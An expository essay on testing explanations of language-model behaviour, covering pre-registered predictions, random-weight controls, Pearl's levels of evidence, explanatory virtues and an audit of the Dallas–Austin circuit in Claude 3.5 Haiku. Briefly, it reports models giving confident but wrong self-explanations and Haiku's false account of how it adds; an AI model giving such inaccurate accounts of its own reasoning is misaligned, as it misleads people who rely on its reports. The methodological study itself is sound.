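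Explanations seem to help less with the outputs that people most want explained. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, using five simulators of different strengths. Explanations from two ordinary Qwen models gave no improvement over the transcript alone. After the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the models' behaviour.

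If a model repeatedly gives answers that differ from those its explanation implies, we can reject the explanation as a statement of the rule the model follows. But a false account of the steps can pass this test if it implies the right answers. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it adds by carrying the 1 would let a reader predict its sums almost perfectly.

### Predicting an intervention before running it

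Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, became famous in the early 1900s for doing arithmetic by tapping his hoof. A commission of experts accepted the performance as genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions whose answers they didn't know. A horse that could calculate should still have answered correctly, but Hans failed, because he had been reading small changes in the questioner's posture. As Šekrst and Geld point out, his correct answers had shown nothing about how he reached them. More correct answers wouldn't have helped, since they were to be expected whether he was calculating or reading posture.

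For the same reason, an intervention inside a language model is informative only if the explanation and its rivals predict different results. We can put this in a formula:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the result if the account is right / chance of the result if the rival is right)

The doctor's researcher could suppress the state that supposedly represents "suspicious growth" and find that the logit of "malignant" falls. If her account made this result 95% likely and the rival "bad news" account made it 80% likely, the result multiplies the odds in favor of her account by only about 1.2. She could also predict that copying in the corresponding state from a smooth-margin report will turn a logit lead of 2 for "malignant" into a lead of between 1 and 2 for "benign". If her account makes this 70% likely and the rival makes it 10% likely, a correct prediction multiplies the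 odds by 7.

A reader who tests an explanation should write down her prediction before running the experiment. Intervening on a language model involves many choices, such as which features to change, at which layer and how strongly. Someone who adjusts these until the expected word appears has tested very little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares the field's situation with psychology's replication crisis, after which many psychologists began registering their analyses in advance. A numerical prediction of how far the logit will fall is also easier to refute than a prediction only that it will fall.

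If a prediction fails, either the account of the steps is wrong or the intervention didn't change what the researcher thought it changed. She can tell which by checking the intermediate states as well as the output. If the prediction succeeds, every other explanation that predicted the same result is still possible, and the intervention may have worked through a pathway that was inactive in the original run.

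### Running the method where there is nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain regions whose activity seemed related to the task. It had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a version of the language model BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. When the researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its internal measurements correlated with whether the review was positive. With 200 measurements and the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about ten such correlations by chance, and a standard correction removes most of them. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the random model's states, and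 it could predict sentiment to some extent. This is possible because even a random network turns different words into different states, so a classifier can learn to recognise words like "awful".

Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced a control of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. The researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroyed its ability to classify, so any map that depended on what it had learned should have changed a lot. Maps based on simple gradients did change, but a popular method called guided backpropagation produced almost the same map after the upper layers were randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. In another test, the researchers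 trained networks on images with shuffled labels and checked whether the maps differed from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

A reader can test an explanation of a token by asking what score the method would give an untrained model. Suppose a researcher reports reading "suspicious growth" from a model's state with 72% accuracy, where chance is 50%. If she gets 68% from the same network with random weights, only 4 of the 22 points above chance come from what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for this comparison because many results that look impressive compared with chance are unimpressive compared with a random network. In an extreme case, Sutter and colleagues used alignment maps to match an algorithm to untrained models. Sparse autoencoders can also find features that look interpretable in transformers with random weights.

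The control needn't take much computation. With 20 random versions of a network, there are 21 scores to rank, including the real one. If training made no difference, the real score would have a 1 in 21 chance of coming first, just under 5%. A researcher can also randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels, or use a checkpoint from early in training. Randomising one block can show whether the result depends on what that block learned, while an early checkpoint can show whether the result appears before the model can do the task.

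If a method gives the same results on a network with random weights, it is not detecting anything the model learned, so its explanations are not credible, however sensible they look. A method that passes this test can still produce a wrong explanation.

### Which evidence supports which claim

A researcher may have run these tests properly and still claim more than they support. Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactuals) to set out what different kinds of evidence support, with a model's refusals as their example:

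| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A state predicts which prompts the model refuses | We can read refusal from this state | The model uses this state to refuse |
| Changing the state changes the refusal rate on the tested prompts | Changing this state affects refusals under these conditions | This is the mechanism for refusal, or the change will work on new kinds of prompt |
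| In one run where the model complied, a specific change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that run | The change would work in other runs |

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. For example, a paper might say that a state "encodes" a concept when a classifier had only read the concept from it. Readers interpret such verbs differently, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap between claims and evidence to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. A mechanistic interpretability survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, notes similar calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

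The doctor's question is at the top level, because she wants to know why the model emitted "benign" in this run. Joshi and colleagues argue that claims about individual cases mostly can't be verified without further assumptions. This seems too pessimistic for a single token from a model whose weights we have. We can rerun the same prompt with one state changed and the same sampling noise, and see which token the model would have emitted.

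When we describe the change, we have to say what we held fixed, since the answer may differ depending on whether later components can respond. The experiment shows what would have happened with a particular list of numbers in place of the original one. A claim about what would have happened "if the model had not represented the margin as smooth" also depends on our having interpreted those numbers correctly.

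Another common mistake is to show that something is sufficient and then call it necessary. Suppose copying the "smooth margin" state into the run on the irregular report changes "malignant" to "benign". The state is then enough to produce "benign" in that run. But the model might still have produced "benign" on the original report without that state, because the professor's remark might have been enough too. To find out, we have to remove the state from the original run.

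### Explanatory virtues

Several explanations may pass every test run so far. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi draw on four approaches in the philosophy of science to propose further criteria. These are explanatory virtues such as accuracy, simplicity, scope, unity with other explanations, and openness to refutation. They think the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues do well on many of these.

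One of the most useful tests comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a good explanation is hard to vary. "The model emitted 'benign' because it has learned patterns in medical text" is easy to vary, since it would work equally well if we replaced "benign" with "malignant". "Because the report calls the margin smooth" wouldn't work for "malignant", since a smooth margin suggests a benign mass. A reader can try this substitution in seconds, without access to the model.

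Simplicity needs more care because people tend to like simple explanations, so choosing the simplest can mean choosing the most satisfying one. It can also favour a false explanation, such as "it borrows from the tens" for a model that subtracts with a bag of heuristics. It therefore makes sense to apply the virtues only to explanations that have passed the tests. Even then, the virtues may not settle which explanation to choose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of two explanations that are mirror images of each other and equally simple, so simplicity is no reason to prefer either.

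### An audit of the Dallas explanation

Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by first representing Texas and then finding its capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model emitted "Sacramento".

To check this explanation, we have to name the alternative, "Sacramento". The prompt calls for a different answer because Dallas is in Texas rather than California, and the proposed cause inside the model is the group of "Texas" features.

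Next, we need a prediction about a change whose result we don't already know. The California features in the original swap came from a prompt whose answer was "Sacramento", so they might represent that answer rather than the state. To test this, we could ask Haiku for the largest city in the state containing Dallas, check that it outputs "Houston", and make the same swap.

| What the California features carry | Expected output after the swap |
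|---|---|
| The state of California | "Los Angeles" |
| The answer "Sacramento" | "Sacramento" |
| Nothing relevant to the question | "Houston", or something unrelated |

If Haiku emitted "Los Angeles" at a strength we had fixed beforehand, the two-step account would have passed a test it could easily have failed. If it emitted "Sacramento", we would have to withdraw the label "California", although the earlier experiment would still have worked as reported.

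As a control, we could inject equally active features from a prompt that has nothing to do with states. If these also produced "Los Angeles", the content of the California features wouldn't explain the result. We should also test the label "Texas". Šekrst and Geld point out that an internal state that is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso could stand for Texas, for those three cities, or for large cities in the southern United States. We could check whether the features are active for Marfa, a small town in Texas, and inactive for Atlanta, a large southern city outside Texas.

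The original experiment has some protection against a spurious finding produced by the method itself, because the researchers measured the swap's effect on Haiku's own output rather than on the replacement model's.

Even if the account passed all these tests, it wouldn't explain how much of the lead of "Austin" came from the direct path between Dallas and Austin, why attention moved the information it did, or how training produced the two steps. It also wouldn't establish whether Haiku uses the same route when someone words the question differently.

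Another answer to the same question is "When the model emitted 'Austin', its internal state represented the Lone Star State." The nickname for Texas is an example from Šekrst and Geld. This answer may well be true, but it fails the first step of the audit. It could be equally true if the model had emitted "Houston" or "Texas", so it doesn't explain why the model emitted "Austin" rather than either of those. We also can't use it to predict what would happen if we replaced the internal state with another, because it doesn't describe what the model does with that state. Nor can we design a control for it, since no output would count against it.

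The description can still feel like an explanation, because a reader who knows that Austin is the capital of Texas will supply the missing step without noticing. To make it testable, we have to say explicitly that the model used the state to find a capital, and that it would have emitted "Sacramento" if California had replaced Texas.
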